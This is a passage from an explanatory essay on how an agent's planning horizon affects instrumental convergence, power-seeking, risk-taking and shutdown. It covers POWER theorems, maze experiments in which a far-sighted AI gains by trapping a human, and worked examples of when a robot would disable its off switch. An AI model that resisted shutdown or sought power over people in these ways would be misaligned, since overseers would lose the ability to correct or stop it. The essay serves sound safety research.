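An agent's average reward can settle at a much shorter horizon than its behaviour does. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result for models in which the agent can travel between any two states in at most H steps on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any γ of at least 1 − δ/H has an average reward within δ of the best possible. With H = 100 and δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9999 is enough. This guarantee may satisfy a designer who cares only about average reward, but it isn't enough for a safety tester, because policies with nearly equal rewards can treat people very differently. The result also doesn't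 cover the shortcut example, because the robot can't return from a permanent loss.

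## Does a longer horizon favour acquiring resources and options?

The orchard robot builds a cart once γ passes about 0.707, because a cart doubles its harvest. A cart would also help a robot that moved firewood or collected leaves. If the same resources help with most goals, a designer who doesn't know a far-sighted agent's goal could still expect it to gather them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so has no instinct to dominate. Turner and colleagues answer with theorems in which the tendency comes from the structure of the environment rather than from instinct.

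### Measuring options with POWER

A state has high POWER if an agent starting there can do well on many different reward functions. To calculate it, draw a reward function at random, find the optimal value from that state, and subtract the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence. Then average over all possible draws and rescale to get a reward per step:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

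In the 2020 version of the theory, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The examples here use a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1).

Suppose the robot doesn't yet know its goal and can wait at either of two gates. The left gate opens onto two plots, and the robot will stay in whichever it picks. The right gate opens onto a path, and one step later the robot can choose among three plots. From the left gate, it earns the better of two rewards from the next step on, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every γ. From the right gate, it earns 1/2 on average while on the path and 3/4 per step after that. The path carries a share 1 − γ of the total weight, so POWER is

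(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The right gate has more POWER only when γ exceeds 2/3, an effective horizon of three steps. With a path of ten steps, this threshold rises to γ = 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps, and with a hundred steps it rises to 0.996, a horizon of 247 steps. Adding plots lowers the threshold. If the one-step path led to 99 plots, the threshold would be γ = 0.34.

POWER is an average over goals, so the discount factor at which a particular robot's best choice switches need not be 2/3. Suppose both gates and the path give a reward of 0.5, and the best plot on the left gives 0.6. If the best plot on the right gives 0.9, a robot choosing between the gates should go right when γ is above 0.25. If that plot gives 0.62, the robot should go right only when γ is above 0.83, and if it gives less than 0.6, the robot should never go right.

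### From no tendency to a count of end states

At γ = 0, an agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. All rewards come from the same distribution, so each neighbour is equally likely to be that state, however many other states it leads to. Turner and colleagues therefore find no instrumental convergence at γ = 0. They also find none, at any γ, in environments where the best policy can't change with γ.

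As γ approaches 1, where the agent ends up matters most. If every route ends in a state the agent never leaves, each of these end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Blackwell optimal policies therefore lead to a given set of end states for 60% of reward functions if that set contains 60% of the end states. In the example of the two gates, 60% of reward functions favour the right gate, which leads to three of the five plots.

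Between these limits, the share can change smoothly even though each robot switches gates abruptly. Suppose the left gate leads at once to one plot and the right gate leads at once to two. The share of reward functions that favour the right gate is 50% at γ = 0, 52% at 0.1, 62% at 0.5 and just under 67% at 0.9, and it approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1. Most of the effect therefore appears by an effective horizon of ten steps (γ = 0.9), and lengthening the horizon further adds almost nothing.

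Turner and colleagues' best-known figure also comes from counting end states. They use a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, where the agent can stay in any of 11 states. The textbook's reward function makes one of these states worth avoiding. The Blackwell optimal policy avoids that state for 10/11 of all reward functions, because each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best place to stay. The same is true of every other state in the grid, and adding end states would bring the fraction closer to 1. The figure applies only in the limit as γ approaches 1. An agent with γ = 0 that is next to the state and can choose among four states, including its current one, would enter it for a quarter of reward functions.

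An agent doesn't always move to the state with the most POWER. Suppose the robot can go either to a shelter or straight to a fork that leads to two plots. At the shelter, it can stay forever or walk on to the fork. As γ approaches 1, the shelter's POWER approaches 3/4 because it offers three places to stay, while the fork's approaches 2/3 because it offers two. Yet only the third of reward functions that make the shelter the best place to stay favour going there. Under the rest, the robot would waste a step by going to the shelter first. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers to show that optimal policies don't, by definition, seek POWER.

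### What "most reward functions" means

The 2020 theorems assume deterministic transitions and rewards drawn independently from one distribution. Turner and colleagues say that without the assumption about rewards they could not prove much of interest, since a tailored distribution can make any part of an environment attractive. The 2021 NeurIPS version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, replaces the assumption about rewards with a condition on the environment's symmetry and allows random transitions.

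The condition is that one set of options contains a copy of another. For example, the left gate might lead to one plot and the right gate to two. Swapping the labels of the two gates, and the labels of the left plot and one of the right plots, turns the left route into a right one. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left, plus one more route. The agent must also have no other way into either side, so this theorem doesn't cover the shelter and the fork.

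"Most" here refers to the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. For any reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller. If the three plots are worth 9, 5 and 1, there are six arrangements, and a very patient robot goes right in the four that put the 9 on the right. The theorem covers any initial belief about the reward function, but it doesn't establish how likely a designer or a training process is to produce each arrangement.

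The 2021 paper also changes the role of the horizon. If the copy matches step by step, the result holds at every γ, so even a fairly short-sighted agent tends to keep its options open. The gate with the path and three plots doesn't meet this condition, because the path delays its plots by a step. This delay stops mattering when γ is close to 1. A second theorem then compares only the recurrent states, which an agent keeps returning to in the long run, and shows that average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A longer horizon makes more pairs of options comparable, and options further away begin to count.

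Neither version of the theorem covers resources in the ordinary sense. Both concern the number of places an agent could end up, so a bigger stockpile matters only if it opens up more of them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation.

### POWER in a maze

Gladstone AI ran experiments that show how the best positions change as the horizon grows. Harris, a co-founder, calculated POWER for agents in small grids, using optimal policies for many reward functions drawn uniformly at random. One grid was a 31-cell maze in which the agent could step to a neighbouring cell or stay put.

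At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions scored about the same. An agent this short-sighted just picks the best cell it can occupy next. By the n/(n + 1) rule, a junction with three exits should score about 0.80, a corridor 0.75 and a dead end 0.67.

At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A junction within seven steps of every cell now scored higher than one ten steps from the far corner, although both had the same number of exits. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER concentrated in fewer and fewer cells. The same pattern appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells. Since the same few hubs are useful for many goals, Harris suggests that far-sighted agents may compete for them.

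In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested this with two agents in the maze. The agent representing a human learned first, and the agent representing an AI then learned to respond to the human's fixed policies. Their reward functions were independent, so their goals were neither aligned nor opposed. The experiment measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

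| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

A longer horizon reduced the conflict when the agents could share a cell. When they couldn't, short-sighted agents both lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they didn't publish the data for that observation.

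The maps show how valuable a position is on average, not what an agent with a particular goal does there. The AI gained POWER from being able to block the corridor, but Harris notes that it had more POWER two steps away, where it kept its own options open, than at the corridor's mouth. Harris also expects an agent's POWER to rise while it gathers resources and fall once it commits to its final goal. For example, a robot that has settled permanently in its favourite plot no longer needs the others.

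### When accumulation stops

An agent can own a little more or a little less of many resources, so its best holding can change gradually as the horizon grows. The standard growth model in economics, which goes back to Ramsey's work on saving, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose k units of capital produce k^0.3 units of output per step, 5% of the capital wears out at each step, and the agent consumes whatever it doesn't reinvest. An extra unit of capital then adds about 0.3k^(−0.7) to output and costs 0.05 in wear. In the long run, the agent holds the amount of capital at which

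0.3k^(−0.7) − 0.05 = ρ,

where ρ is its rate of time preference, equal to the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ.

| Rate of time preference ρ | γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Long-run capital | Long-run consumption per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.909 | 11 | 2.7 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 21 | 4.8 | 1.36 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 101 | 10.0 | 1.49 |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | unlimited | 12.9 | 1.51 |

Here, a longer horizon always raises the optimal stock of capital, and does so smoothly. The cart produces a flip because half a cart is useless. If capital came only in whole units, the optimal stock would rise in a series of small flips.

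A long horizon alone doesn't imply unlimited accumulation. Beyond 12.9 units of capital, maintaining an extra unit uses more output than it produces, and at 20 units consumption would fall to 1.46. Even an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to hold that much forever.

The ceiling depends on diminishing returns. If output were always 10% of capital, the return after wear would be 5% at any scale. Assuming each extra unit of consumption is worth less to them than the last, an agent with a ρ of 4% would then let its capital grow without limit, while a slightly less patient agent, with a ρ of 6%, would run it down. Neither model includes rivals, so neither covers capital an agent might want for defence or to keep others out.

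### What counts as a separate option

Counts of end states depend on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose the robot has two commands and the state includes a log of every command it has issued. Each state then has exactly two successors and never recurs, so the possible futures form a tree. If rewards are independent across the states of this tree, every state has the same POWER at every γ, including states in which the robot has broken down, as long as the log keeps recording its commands. The tendency to seek options therefore disappears, even though the orchard itself is unchanged.

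Turner accepts this point but replies that most reward functions on such a tree reward arbitrary sequences of commands, unlike the goals people would give a machine. A reward function carried over from the original model does not depend on the log and preserves the original tendency. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about which goals are plausible, as well as on the environment's structure.

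Random events can break the symmetry that the 2021 theorems need. Turner and colleagues apply one of these theorems to the video game *Pac-Man* to show that most Blackwell optimal policies avoid dying immediately. But the theorem doesn't apply if a ghost moves at random. Dying immediately leads to one particular end state with certainty, while a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular end state, because each one includes the ghost's position. The options after survival therefore contain no copy of immediate death.

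The tendency to favour more options may persist when the outcomes of the robot's choices are random. Suppose the left gate leads to one plot, while on the right the robot chooses between two coin tosses, each of which sends it to one of a different pair of plots. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the right gate is still optimal for about 62% of reward functions, compared with 67% if the robot could choose directly between two plots.

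*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every γ.

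If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If a capable agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The second possibility seems more plausible. Counting states is informative only if they differ in ways that matter to the goals the agent might have.

### From useful power to harmful power

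Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. For example, money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value other things. Thorstad argues that the theorems support at most the weaker claims.

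The horizon affects how strong such a competing value must be. Suppose the robot can seize the neighbour's field and earn 1 extra apple per step from the next step on. If its reward function subtracts 100 once for the theft, seizing the field is optimal when γ exceeds about 0.990, an effective horizon of 101 steps. If the reward function instead subtracts 2 at every step for as long as the robot holds the field, seizing it is never optimal. With a long enough horizon, the gain from a resource that keeps producing reward outweighs any one-off penalty for taking it, but no horizon makes that gain outweigh a larger per-step penalty that lasts as long as the gain does.

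The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questions whether disempowering people would preserve an agent's options. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that capable agents may favour keeping options open, but notes that an agent has fewer ways to interact with others when there are fewer of them. Gallow also warns that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable. If power means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, for example, it is useful by definition.

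Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is true in the idea without relying on rewards at each step. In the model, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some more. An agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position's set of distributions extends the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

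Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets a random draw from the other nine. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving a chance of 1/12 for each of the rest. Which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goal. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second position, which is worth 1/4 to it, while the first is worth 1/9.

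This difficulty matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would have an incentive to seek such power unless they had to give up a great deal to do so or their prospects were already very good. The argument supports much weaker conclusions about agents in a world where many others can resist them.

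Delay doesn't matter to Tarsney's agents, because they value only the final outcome, but it does matter to an agent that discounts future rewards. If gaining power takes 50 steps and brings no reward in the meantime, everything the agent achieves afterwards is worth only 0.5% of what it would be without the delay at γ = 0.9, compared with 61% at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent may therefore not seek even near-absolute power if it takes long enough to acquire.

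### Agents whose goals aren't random

Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, and rearrangements of that function don't affect its behaviour. Someone who helps an old lady across the street didn't avoid robbing her by luck, however many worse actions were available. Similarly, training may make some reward functions far more likely than others. Thorstad argues that a system that can learn values fairly well could reliably acquire harmless ones, even if most rearrangements of them would be dangerous.

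Turner and colleagues answer that ordinary goals favour power-seeking, as random ones do. For example, a machine rewarded each time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine earns nothing once someone deactivates it. They conclude that designers need a specific reason to believe a reward function is safe. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. These replies support caution, but they don't establish how often training produces power-seeking agents.

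Real agents also fail to find optimal policies, and a longer horizon doesn't help an agent seek options it hasn't found. In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left to two end states or right to three. Two of the three on the right require exact actions that the agent would almost never discover. The right side has more POWER when measured by optimal policies, but the left has more when measured by the policies the agent knows, because it can reach two known end states there and only one on the right.

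A later result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which Thorstad lists among the power-seeking theorems, applies to retargetable decision rules, whether or not they are optimal. A rule is retargetable if changing its settings can change where it sends the agent. If each setting that leads to the smaller set of options corresponds to several different settings that lead to the larger one, most settings lead to the larger set. Suppose one plot lies on the left and three lie on the right, and a robot always goes to the second-best plot, so its choice is never optimal. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the plots, 18 send the robot right and 6 send it left.

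The horizon still matters, because changing later rewards can't retarget a rule that responds only to the next reward. The theorem also doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because it counts possible settings but doesn't show which ones training will produce.

Turner has since come to doubt that optimal policies predict how trained systems behave. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that reward reinforces some of a system's internal computations during training, and that the resulting system need not be trying to obtain reward. If so, its planning horizon also need not match the γ its designers used in training. A system trained with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, could learn a goal that extends much further ahead, or one that ends with the next task.

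## Does a longer horizon make an agent more cautious?

A longer horizon makes an agent more cautious about a risk it would have to take repeatedly. It can also make the agent more willing to take a one-time risk for a lasting gain. Two examples show why. In both, a robot earns nothing after it is destroyed.

### Climbing a tree and crossing a stream

Suppose the robot can pick from a ladder and earn 1 apple per step, or climb the branches and earn 2, with a 5% chance at each step of a fall that destroys it. The ladder is worth 1/(1 − γ). The robot survives each step of climbing with probability 0.95, so climbing is worth

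2 + 2(0.95γ) + 2(0.95γ)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.95γ).

The ladder is better when 1.05γ > 1. This puts γ above 20/21, or about 0.952, and the effective horizon above 21 steps.

Now suppose the robot earns 1 apple per step where it stands, but an orchard across a flooded stream would give it 2 per step forever. Crossing takes one step, during which the robot picks nothing, and has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. Staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and crossing is worth 0.9 × 2γ/(1 − γ). The robot should cross when γ is above 1/1.8, or about 0.556, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 2.25 steps.

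| γ | Ladder, or staying | Climbing | Crossing | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | climb; stay |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.8 | 16.2 | climb; cross |
| 0.99 | 100 | 33.6 | 178.2 | ladder; cross |

Patience discourages climbing and encourages crossing, and at no discount factor does the robot avoid both risks.

The difference comes from when the gains arrive. Climbing has the higher expected reward at each of the first 14 steps and the lower one after that, because by then the robot has probably fallen. Crossing loses the robot 1 apple now but gains it 0.8 on average at every later step. In each case, the option with the higher expected reward changes only once, so lengthening the horizon switches the agent's preference once, towards the option with the higher later reward. A patient agent can therefore also reject a one-time risk if the gain is immediate. If a single leap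 brings one extra apple and a 10% chance of destruction, leaping is optimal only when γ is below about 0.909.

The size of the risk matters too. If climbing destroys the robot with probability h at each step, the ladder is better once the effective horizon exceeds 1 + 1/h steps, which is 101 steps for a 1% risk. If crossing the stream has a 50% or greater chance of destroying the robot, no horizon is long enough to make crossing worthwhile, because crossing then doesn't raise the expected later reward.

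The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a danger that grows with time spent in a situation a state risk, and one that comes from moving to a new situation a step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid impacts as an example of a state risk, and notes that such risks are a reason to act soon. An agent may have to accept a step risk to end a state risk. Suppose the robot earns 1 apple per step on a crumbling bank that has a 5% chance of destroying it at each step. It can move to firm ground in one step without losing any apples, but the move has a 10% chance of destroying it. Moving is optimal when γ is above 10/19, or about 0.526, so a far-sighted robot accepts the larger one-time risk to end the smaller recurring one.

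A series of gambles can be dangerous even when each one is worthwhile. Suppose ten streams lie in a row, and each crossing doubles the robot's harvest at the same 10% risk. A robot with γ above 0.556 tries to cross all ten, which multiplies its expected reward per step by 357 but gives it only a 35% chance of surviving all the crossings.

### Whose losses the agent avoids

A patient robot uses the ladder to protect its own future apples. Suppose instead that climbing never harms the robot but has a 5% chance at each step of dropping a branch on a passer-by. As with the neighbour's greenhouse, a reward function that counts only apples makes the harmful choice optimal at every γ. If the reward function also subtracts c at the time of each accident, climbing earns 2 − 0.05c per step on average. The robot then uses the ladder if c is above 20 and climbs if c is below 20, whatever the value of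 γ.

A longer horizon can even increase the danger to other people. Suppose the robot has no ladder, but can shift the whole 5% risk from itself to people below by giving up some apples at each step. As γ rises, the robot becomes more cautious, but only about its own safety. It would give up at most 0.1 of its 2 apples per step at γ = 0.5, 0.62 at γ = 0.9, and 1.66 at γ = 0.99.

### When avoiding a bad state is the whole objective

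A designer could remove the apples from the objective and require only that the agent stay out of a bad state. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* applies the overtaking criterion to the probability that the agent stays out of that state.

Even the overtaking criterion can favour a large one-off risk. The paper's main example is about reaching a target, but it becomes a safety problem if the goal is to avoid the target instead. Suppose path A has an 11% chance of destruction at every step, while path B has a 50% chance at the first step and a 10% chance at every later one. After ten steps, the chance of survival is 31% on A and 19% on B. B becomes the safer path only from the 53rd step, when the chance of survival is about 0.2% on either. The criterion still selects B, because B remains safer at every longer horizon.

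An agent that earns 1 for each step it survives would choose A at every γ. It survives an average of about 9.1 steps on A, counting the step that destroys it, and 6 on B. A designer would probably also prefer A, unless the agent was useful only if it operated for more than 50 steps.

The probability of surviving many steps is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, which an agent can maximise like ordinary reward. A 50% risk subtracts 0.693 from this sum, an 11% risk subtracts 0.117 and a 10% risk subtracts 0.105. B therefore falls 0.577 behind A at the first step and gains about 0.011 on A at each later step, so the crossover comes after 52 more steps.

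The paper uses this conversion to prove that when each action can lead to only one state besides the bad one, there is a fixed policy that no deterministic plan overtakes. If the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, so that exact ties have probability zero, the fixed policy with the lowest long-run risk per step overtakes every other fixed policy.

With exact ties, there may be no best policy. Suppose each step has a 50% risk, but once, whenever it chooses, the robot can take a step with no risk followed by a step with a 75% risk. This doesn't change its chance of surviving the two steps, which is 1/4, but it doubles its chance of having survived to the end of the first. As with the robot that could borrow an apple only once, choosing the moment at random beats every fixed plan, and a random choice that tends to wait longer eventually does better still.

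### Agents that dislike risk

The robots so far care only about expected reward. One common way to model risk aversion replaces the expected value of the total discounted reward Z with

−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λZ)],

where a larger λ means stronger aversion. This is the sure amount that the agent would accept in place of the gamble.

For a robot with λ = 0.1, crossing the stream is optimal only for γ between about 0.563 and 0.954. Crossing leaves a 10% chance of earning nothing, so the expectation in the formula never falls below 0.1, and crossing is never worth more than 10 × ln 10, or about 23. The value of staying, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, crossing is worth 13.9 and staying is worth 10, so the robot crosses. At γ = 0.99, crossing is worth 23 and staying is worth 100, so it stays. A longer horizon raises the stakes, which makes a risk-averse agent more cautious.

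Blackwell optimality holds for such preferences only in a weaker form, because the best action can change as discounting shrinks the stakes. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) illustrates this with a game that repeats every two steps. In each round the agent chooses between a coin toss for a prize of 8 and a sure payment of 1 plus a 10% chance of the same prize. The prize arrives one step after the choice. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the coin toss is worth 0.69 per round and the other option is worth 1.11.

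At γ = 0.5, the best plan is to take the sure payment in the first round and toss the coin in every later one. This plan is worth 1.64, compared with 1.53 for always taking the sure payment and 1.21 for always tossing. By the second round, discounting has shrunk the prize from 8 to 1. With so little at stake, the agent chooses almost entirely by expected reward, which favours the coin. As γ rises, the agent takes the sure payment for more rounds, from 1 at γ = 0.5 to 3 at γ = 0.9 and 28 at γ = 0.99, but it always switches to the coin eventually. Because the switch keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, no single policy is optimal for every γ close to 1.

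Bäuerle and colleagues prove a substitute for Blackwell's theorem. For any step chosen in advance, there is a discount factor above which the rule the agent uses at that step would give the best risk-adjusted average reward if used forever. In the game, that rule is to take the sure payment, which averages 0.55 per step against 0.35 for the coin. Pitera and Stettner contrast this rule with the one the agent eventually settles on at a fixed discount factor, which in the game is to toss the coin. The agent is therefore cautious in the opening rounds and gambles in the later ones, so a tester who watched only one of these periods would misjudge it.

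These theorems don't cover permanent destruction. Pitera and Stettner assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step, so no state is a trap. The weaker conditions used by Bäuerle and colleagues allow a trap only if every policy is certain to fall into it within a fixed number of steps. Pitera and Stettner also note that with infinitely many states, even the weaker form of Blackwell optimality can fail without further assumptions.

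Changing how the agent combines risk and time can restore the optimality of fixed policies, which always take the same action in a given state. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) drop discounting, so later stakes count in full, and prove that some fixed policy is optimal for processes that are certain to end. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes another approach that also gives an optimal fixed policy. It keeps discounting but adjusts for risk at each step instead of once for the total.

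A designer who doesn't know the exact risks can plan for the worst case. Suppose the risk of climbing is between 1% and 10% per step. A robot that plans for 10% switches to the ladder at a horizon of 11 steps, while one that assumes 1% switches only at 101. If the risk of crossing the stream could be as high as 50%, a robot that plans for the worst case never crosses. *Beyond discounted returns* proves that if the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, there is a discount factor above which every optimal fixed policy also has the best worst-case average reward. The proof doesn't establish how high that discount factor is.

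### Learning where the dangers are

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to explore, and exploring can destroy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, the gap between such an agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position goes to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap can do no better from there and so meets it easily.

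They prove that such an agent eventually faces either destruction or incapacitation, which here means permanently losing any real opportunity to destroy itself. The argument has two steps:

- The agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after a thousand attempts. In some possible environment that has looked identical so far, the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this possibility, so it tries again, and keeps doing so without end.
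- Repeated attempts are eventually fatal. If one course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem's conclusion holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that approach the best value only on average over time.

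"Incapacitation" can be harmless. For example, if the orchard's owner fences off the only ravine, the robot can no longer destroy itself there. But the theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the robot keeps having opportunities to burn down the neighbour's barn, it will eventually do so.

A short horizon doesn't protect such an agent, because the theorem holds for any discounting scheme that gives future rewards a finite total weight. The theorem covers agents such as Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded, and leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be.

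Much research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming there are none. Boone and Tuynman make this assumption. Cohen and colleagues argue that it may have misled work on safe exploration, because algorithms built on it ignore the outcomes that matter most. If irreversible mistakes are possible, a designer has to either give up the guarantee that the agent will eventually do as well as possible in every environment, or let someone else explore for it, such as a human mentor.

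An agent that weighs the likely benefit of exploring against the reward it would give up may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with one action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and another that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to that date never coming. With γ = 0.9, it should try the uncertain action at the start. If it tries at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward.

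A longer horizon changes that decision. At γ = 0.9, another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 9%, but at γ = 0.999 a 0.1% chance is enough. With the longer horizon, trying again about a dozen steps later is better than giving up. Exploring resembles crossing the stream, since the agent accepts a one-time loss for a possible permanent gain. If each try also had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, no horizon would justify a try with less than a 1% chance of success.

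This protection depends on the agent's beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a bandit problem in which a high-reward option could be a trap. Agents that started out with the false belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing the trapped option and often suffered the catastrophe. Acting on a randomly drawn belief, a standard way to explore, helped only slightly. An agent that treated the danger as unknown and planned for the worst avoided the trap. However, in a version where only 1% of worlds were risky, its caution made it lose substantially more reward than the other agents.

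An agent can also be allowed to do nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this option for an agent that has no mentor and can cause unlimited loss with a single action. The gap per step between its cautious algorithm and the best policy shrinks towards zero, as long as situations keep coming from the same distribution.

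## Does a longer horizon make an agent resist shutdown?

A robot that earns reward only while it runs faces a recurring risk that its owner will switch it off, much like the risk of a fall. The longer the robot's planning horizon, the more it would give up to remove the risk of shutdown.

### What staying switched on is worth

Suppose the orchard robot earns 1 apple per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that the owner shuts it down permanently. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, the chance of shutdown works like extra discounting, so its expected discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ). If it disables the switch, its expected discounted return is 1/(1 − γ).

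| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Value with the switch | Value without it | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |

If the robot must give up 10 apples at once to disable the switch, disabling it is optimal for every γ above about 0.973, an effective horizon of 37 steps. The robot would run for 100 steps on average even if it left the switch alone. As γ increases, the optimal choice changes only once, as in any simple choice between less now and more later. The change happens at a horizon of 162 steps if the robot must give up 100 apples, and at about 1,090 steps if it must give up 1,000.

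Suppose instead that the robot has to guard the switch at every step to avoid shutdown, which leaves less time for picking. It would give up as much as 8% of its harvest to do this at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999.

All of this assumes that the robot does better running than switched off. Suppose instead that it loses 1 apple per step while it runs, and nothing afterwards. With the same 1% chance of shutdown per step, it would give up as many as 8 apples at γ = 0.9, 49 at γ = 0.99 and 90 at γ = 0.999 to switch itself off. This amount never exceeds 99, because the owner would probably shut it down before long anyway, whereas the amount that a robot that does better running would give up to prevent shutdown has no limit. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, discuss a design of this kind, with negative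 rewards everywhere except at shutdown. They consider it fairly safe but not very useful, since the agent switches itself off instead of working.

### Thornley's three theorems

The robot's choice depends on its particular reward function and method of discounting. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives a similar conflict from weaker assumptions about an agent's preferences. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

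In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and its choice changes only the probability of the press. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers to keep running reliably tries to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down reliably tries to cause it. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

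According to the Second Theorem, it is hard to make a useful agent that has no preferences between short and long runs. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can compare any two options, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. For example, an agent that is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 4 in a long one must prefer 5 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one.

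Neither theorem takes into account that tampering with a button uses up time and energy. The Third Theorem does, and this is where patience comes in. It has four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
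- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.

The agent must also be patient in at least one case, meaning that it would give up some utility early for more later and would refuse the opposite trade. Suppose the robot prefers picking 9 apples today and 12 tomorrow to picking 10 on both days, and prefers 10 on both days to 11 today and 8 tomorrow. A discounting robot has both preferences if its γ per day is above 0.5. Now add the option of picking 10 apples today and shutting down tomorrow. There are three cases:

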